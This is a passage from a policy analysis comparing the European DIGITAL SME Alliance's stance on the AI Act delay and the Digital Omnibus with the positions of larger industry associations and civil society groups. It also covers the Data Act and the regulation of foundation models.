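Some of DIGITAL SME's stated principles fit the case for the extension. In the release, Grün complained that innovative SMEs lack a regulatory framework that allows them to scale, and an SME that scales successfully may become a small mid-cap. In its earlier work on the AI Act, the association had also asked for proportional fines, and a ceiling based on a percentage of turnover is closer to that than a flat €15 million. These are inferences from general statements in which the association did not mention companies above the SME limit.

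Other statements suggest less support for the extension. Someone who shares Grün's view that lawmakers overlook smaller companies could object to sharing SME privileges with companies three times the size. The release also shows limited enthusiasm for growth as a strategy. DIGITAL SME wrote that creating a few "EU champions" can be useful but that imitating Big Tech will fail, and it placed more emphasis on European companies combining their products and working across borders. That approach does not depend on helping individual companies outgrow the SME category.

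DIGITAL SME also warned the Commission against giving foreign technology incumbents new advantages. The extension should not worry the alliance much in this respect, because the largest foreign companies are far above the size limits.

Its members' interests probably differ as well. A software company with 240 staff could need the extension after its next round of hiring. A company with ten staff may never grow large enough to use it, and could have to share priority in the EU-level sandbox with much bigger applicants.

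## How the position compared with larger industry groups and civil society

DIGITAL SME and most other business associations wanted the high-risk rules to start later. Unlike most of the larger technology groups, however, DIGITAL SME wanted the start date to depend on the compliance tools, and it asked for few cuts to the rules. Civil society organisations opposed both the delay and most of the cuts.

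### How long to wait, and for what

On 3 July 2025, nearly 50 chief executives of major European companies asked the Commission for a two-year pause, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. The EU AI Champions Initiative, a business coalition led by the investment firm General Catalyst, published their letter. The signatories include the heads of Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and the French AI developer Mistral. A two-year pause would have moved the start date for the listed high-risk uses to August 2028, eight months after the date in the final law.

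The chief executives mentioned that standards and guidelines were unfinished, but they did not tie the length of the pause to their completion. They also wanted lawmakers to use the two years to simplify the rules, which would have left companies with lighter duties afterwards. DIGITAL SME asked for the same duties at a later date. The chief executives also asked to pause the duties for general-purpose models, which were due to start in August 2025, but the Commission did not grant that request.

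After the Commission published its own proposal, larger technology associations mostly wanted to keep its long-stop dates and drop the readiness condition. CCIA Europe, the Brussels arm of an international association of computer and internet companies, took this view in *Simplifying AI rules for a competitive Europe* (2026). It objected that the Commission could bring forward the duties for listed uses with six months' notice, which it considered too short. It asked lawmakers to make the two long-stop dates fixed, and they later did.

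DIGITALEUROPE, a separate association whose members include global corporations and national trade bodies, wanted the same two dates. In *AI omnibus* (2026), a position paper of 16 February, it accepted linking deadlines to standards but disliked leaving the date to a Commission assessment. It said industry usually needs at least twelve months after the Commission cites a standard, twice what DIGITAL SME requested. Product makers' long development and certification cycles may explain some of the difference.

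DIGITALEUROPE also wanted lawmakers to adopt the delay separately, so that the deadline would not rush debate on the other changes. Several business organisations repeated this request on 12 March 2026 in the *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus*, published by the European Round Table for Industry. They pointed to a precedent in sustainability law, where the Commission proposed a separate delay in February 2025 and Parliament approved it on 3 April.

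Lawmakers kept the AI package together, which nearly caused the problem the industry groups had predicted. Negotiations collapsed on 28 April 2026 over how the AI Act should fit with product safety laws, according to techUK's *EU AI Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026). Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, less than three months before the high-risk rules were originally due to apply. A separate delay would have protected small companies from that uncertainty, but DIGITAL SME does not ask for one in its published texts.

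Some representatives of large companies wanted a readiness condition. Niestadt reports that Connect Europe and GSMA, which represent telecoms operators, asked for the duties to start one year after the harmonised standards were in place.

SMEunited's position was the closest to DIGITAL SME's. In the statement published by EUbusiness, Salminen welcomed a delay until standards and guidance were ready. SMEunited later called it necessary to link the dates to both. Its condition left out sandboxes, which reach few companies, so it would be easier to meet than DIGITAL SME's and is probably better designed.

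### How far to cut the rules

In its October 2025 texts, DIGITAL SME asked only for more time. In November it welcomed the Commission's simplifications without proposing further cuts to the AI Act. BusinessEurope, which represents national business federations, asked for more that same day, saying in *Digital Omnibus proposals* (2025) that the measures "must be strengthened". It also described the package as a response to business owners' long-standing demands and denied that the Commission had yielded to external pressure.

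DIGITALEUROPE made the most detailed list of cuts. Among other changes, DIGITALEUROPE asked lawmakers to:

- apply AI requirements to all regulated products through each product's own safety law;
- abolish the registration of high-risk systems, partly because a central database could attract attackers;
- replace the Act's fundamental rights impact assessments with the data protection assessments that the GDPR already requires;
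- remove the authorities' power to demand source code;
- delete the article on common specifications, the Commission's substitute for missing standards.

The last item could hurt DIGITAL SME's members. DIGITALEUROPE argued that common specifications discourage investment in harmonised standards. But if small companies need an official text to follow, as DIGITAL SME says, they have a strong interest in having common specifications to use when a harmonised standard is late.

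DIGITAL SME welcomed taking the AI literacy duty away from companies, whereas DIGITALEUROPE preferred to keep a flexible duty and enforce it later. DIGITALEUROPE feared that if the Commission and 27 governments had to "encourage" training, companies would face a stream of uncoordinated guidance.

CCIA Europe wanted to extend the relief for SMEs and small mid-caps to every company. It argued that the danger of an AI system depends on its nature and use, and that company size is a poor measure of risk. This is a reasonable objection to lighter safety duties for small firms, but it is weaker for fines, because a fine that would bankrupt a small company may hardly affect a large one. CCIA Europe's request included penalties and, taken literally, would have reduced the maximum fine for most breaches from €3 billion to €15 million for a company with €100 billion in turnover.

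CCIA Europe also asked lawmakers to clarify that compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act counts as compliance with the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement. DIGITAL SME had listed this among the omnibus's benefits two months earlier.

Industry got part of what it wanted on regulated products. AI requirements will now apply to machinery through machinery law, while medical devices remain subject to both the AI Act and medical device law. In a press release of 7 May, also titled *AI omnibus* (2026), DIGITALEUROPE called the machinery change a major win and regretted the outcome for medical technology, where it says 95% of companies are SMEs.

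DIGITALEUROPE claimed that the change would save a typical SME up to €600,000 in duplicated first-year costs. This is almost certainly too high, because the joint industry statement uses the same figure, from the same study, for the entire initial cost of a high-risk system, including staff and certification. Only part of that cost is duplication, and machinery makers will still have to meet AI requirements. The study's publishers, the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute, also had a stake in the debate. The association signed the chief executives' letter, and the institute shares its name with the firm that led the initiative. The joint statement quotes the Commission's estimate as up to €319,000 at the start and €150,000 a year afterwards.

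### Civil society's objections

Unlike the chief executives, 43 organisations and a group of academics opposed any delay to the AI Act. Their letter, EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), was sent to the Commission six days after the chief executives' letter and asked it to concentrate on enforcing the Act. The signatories include the digital rights network EDRi and the consumer organisations BEUC and ANEC.

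The letter called it "especially regrettable" that parts of industry cited late standards as a reason for delay, because it held industry mainly responsible for the lateness. It refers to research on companies' influence over standard-setting, but that influence does not by itself show that companies made the standards late. DIGITALEUROPE attributes the lateness to the novelty of the subject and says serious work could begin only after the Act was adopted. Even if large companies did slow the work, small firms with little say in it would be among those harmed. DIGITAL SME had long complained that standard-setting was not open enough to small firms.

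In November 2025, shortly before the Commission published the omnibus, 127 organisations signed Amnesty International's *The EU must uphold hard-won protections for digital human rights*. They warned that the package would delay penalties for selling dangerous AI systems. They also objected to the plan to remove a registration duty, because a provider could then decide that its system was not high-risk without the public knowing. A person refused a benefit, for example, would find it harder to discover that such a system had contributed to the decision. Parliament and the Council both restored the duty in their negotiating positions.

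EDRi also argued, in *Forthcoming Digital Omnibus would mark point of no return* (2025), that the changes would punish companies that want legal certainty and follow the rules. For instance, a recruitment software firm that prepared for August 2026 would have paid for testing and documentation well before a competitor that waited. EDRi gives no figures, and the firm could still use its preparation to win cautious customers. The early spending is still a real cost, and DIGITAL SME's texts do not mention it, although some of its own members may have prepared early too.

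The November appeal also asked the EU to give companies better guidance and tools without changing the laws. DIGITAL SME wanted the same tools, but the two sides disagreed about whether, until the tools were available, the risk should fall on the company, which might misunderstand its duties, or on the person its system assesses.

In 2026, before the final negotiations, civil society groups asked lawmakers to reject the AI Omnibus. In Amnesty International's *Safeguard the AI Act*, they warned that people would lack timely protection from high-risk systems such as biometric identification and AI used in schools. They also criticised the lack of an impact assessment and new limits on the power of fundamental rights bodies to request documents directly from companies. If lawmakers had rejected the Omnibus, the duties for listed high-risk uses would have started in August 2026, before the Commission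 had cited any harmonised AI standards. The letter does not explain how a ten-person company could have complied without those standards.

BEUC opposed the delay, but as a fallback it asked in *AI Omnibus* (2026), its April recommendations to the negotiators, that any delay be "unconditional and non-renewable". This was close to the position of CCIA Europe, which wanted to keep the duties from starting early, whereas BEUC wanted to prevent a further delay. A readiness condition with no latest start date, like DIGITAL SME's, could not satisfy BEUC.

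| Organisation | Start of the high-risk duties | Other changes to the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| European DIGITAL SME Alliance | August 2027 or six months after the tools are ready, whichever is later | None requested in its letter |
| SMEunited | After standards and guidance are ready | None requested in its November 2025 statement |
| EU AI Champions Initiative | Two years later than planned | Pause for general-purpose models, further simplification |
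| DIGITALEUROPE | December 2027 and August 2028 | Extensive cuts |
| CCIA Europe | December 2027 and August 2028 | SME relief for all companies, fewer overlaps |
| BEUC | No delay; fixed dates as a fallback | Opposed most of the cuts |
| EDRi and co-signatories | No delay | Opposed reopening the Act |

### Dependence on foreign technology

DIGITAL SME's most distinctive argument was that simplification would not be enough on its own. In its November press release, it said that Europe imports more than 80% of its digital services and that lighter rules will not reverse this without an equally ambitious industrial strategy. It does not give a source for the 80% or explain how it measures imports. Business groups later wrote in the joint industry statement that Europe could strengthen its digital sovereignty only by removing unnecessary regulatory burdens. Both claims can be true, because removing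 burdens could be necessary without being enough.

The reasoning behind the claim does not depend on the exact figure. A small European vendor may lose a contract because the customer already uses a large foreign platform, or because the vendor has no well-known clients to vouch for it. Simpler paperwork would not solve either problem. DIGITAL SME therefore asked governments to create demand for European products, starting with a preference for those products in the coming revision of EU procurement rules. The state would act as an "anchor customer", whose orders bring in revenue and show other buyers that a product works.

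The association also wanted an industrial policy that rewards small companies for making their products work together, selling them in bundles and sharing the revenue. This would help because a ministry that wants email, storage and video calls from one supplier cannot buy them from a company that makes only one of the three. DIGITAL SME argued that European firms cannot rely on US-style capital markets to grow as large as their rivals, and that they can compete in platform markets only if governments step in.

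Finally, it demanded digital public infrastructure, meaning basic digital services that Europe controls and private companies help build. As an example, it cited a suggestion by Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, to combine the EU's digital identity wallet with a payment system. If enough people used the wallet, it could also carry other services, such as messaging.

These ideas address the causes of dependence more directly than the omnibus does, but DIGITAL SME did not define a European product, which is hard to do when so many European applications run on American cloud services. It also did not estimate how much more public buyers might have to pay. None of the three demands was part of the Digital Omnibus, so the association would have to win them in other legislation.

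In the briefing for members of Parliament, Niestadt gives European preference in procurement as DIGITAL SME's example of further action and credits SMEunited with the call to link the start date to standards.

### The Data Act and foundation models

DIGITAL SME was also more willing than the larger technology groups to defend existing digital laws. The Data Act gives users of connected products access to the data they generate and requires cloud providers to make switching to a competitor easier. In September 2025, DIGITAL SME coordinated a statement by 18 associations, *European Business Associations Urge Strong and Ambitious Implementation of the Data Act*. The signatories include SMEunited, Insurance Europe, several car industry groups and FIA Region I (2025), which represents motoring organisations and published the text on 12 September.

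The associations asked the Commission to enforce the Data Act fully and to resist what they called Big Tech lobbying for later enforcement and looser interoperability rules. Five months later, in *AI Act delay is not enough* (2026), DIGITALEUROPE instead named the Data Act's mandatory data-sharing among the heaviest burdens on European industry and asked lawmakers to reduce those burdens.

The joint statement also says that SMEs and small mid-caps should not face excessive red tape under the Data Act. This is only weak evidence that DIGITAL SME would support small mid-cap relief in the AI Act, because the statement is a shared text about a different law.

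About six weeks after criticising calls to delay the Data Act, DIGITAL SME called for a delay to the AI Act. The Data Act often gives small companies rights against larger ones, whereas the AI Act's high-risk rules give them duties. But the association did not hold both laws to its principle that enforcement must follow readiness. In its Data Act statement, it asked for timely guidance and model contracts without suggesting that enforcement should wait for them. Its position is easier to explain by how each law affects small firms than by that principle.

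DIGITAL SME's view of foundation models also fits this explanation. Its 2022 paper *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators* described a problem for small firms that build products on another company's model. They cannot inspect the model's training data or fully document how it works, so they may be unable to meet duties that depend on this information. DIGITAL SME wanted the model's provider to do a fair share of the compliance work before selling access. It also warned members of Parliament about Big Tech lobbyists posing as representatives of small firms.

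The dispute returned in late 2023, when Germany, France and Italy proposed that foundation model providers regulate themselves. The German broadcaster DW reported DIGITAL SME's warning that this would shift compliance onto smaller companies further down the supply chain. In *Tiered based regulation of AI foundation models to support SME innovation*, the association supported light treatment for start-ups and medium-sized developers but wanted outside assessments for large, dominant providers. It suggested identifying dominant providers by computing power and number of consumer and business users.

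Around the same time, DIGITALEUROPE (2023) and other industry bodies urged lawmakers not to regulate foundation models "out of existence". They also worried about new European developers, whom DIGITAL SME's plan would largely have spared. They and DIGITAL SME disagreed mainly about the dominant providers, which DIGITAL SME had described a year earlier as a handful of companies based outside Europe.

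### Whether a general delay helps the incumbents

DIGITAL SME's letter supports a delay for companies of every size, which is hard to reconcile with the association's warning against new advantages for foreign incumbents. Such a delay gives a large American vendor of recruitment software the same extra time as a ten-person European competitor, although by the association's own account only the competitor needs it. Toffaletti's op-ed avoided most of this problem by making a narrower request, and it also urged the EU to resist pressure from powerful incumbents.

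The association's texts support the argument that a general delay could help small firms more than large ones, even though both get the same extra months. If the rules had started before the tools were ready, some small firms might have withdrawn their products and lost their customers to larger rivals that could carry on. A delay would prevent that. The argument is plausible, but DIGITAL SME has no figures on how many firms would have withdrawn.

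Unlike the chief executives' request, the letter also left the duties for general-purpose models in place, which was consistent with DIGITAL SME's earlier position. It had spent years demanding these obligations for the largest model developers, including some that give smaller firms information about the models they build on.

The reply is weakest on products already on the market, which Article 111 exempts until their design changes significantly. DIGITALEUROPE noted in its February paper that, under a recital in the Commission's draft, this exemption also covers later copies of the same model. An established vendor could therefore keep selling an old product, while a start-up entering the market in 2028 would have to meet the duties from its first sale. A longer delay lets vendors bring more products under the exemption, and large vendors usually have more products. Under the SME-only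 delay in the op-ed, large vendors would have had to meet the original deadline for new products.
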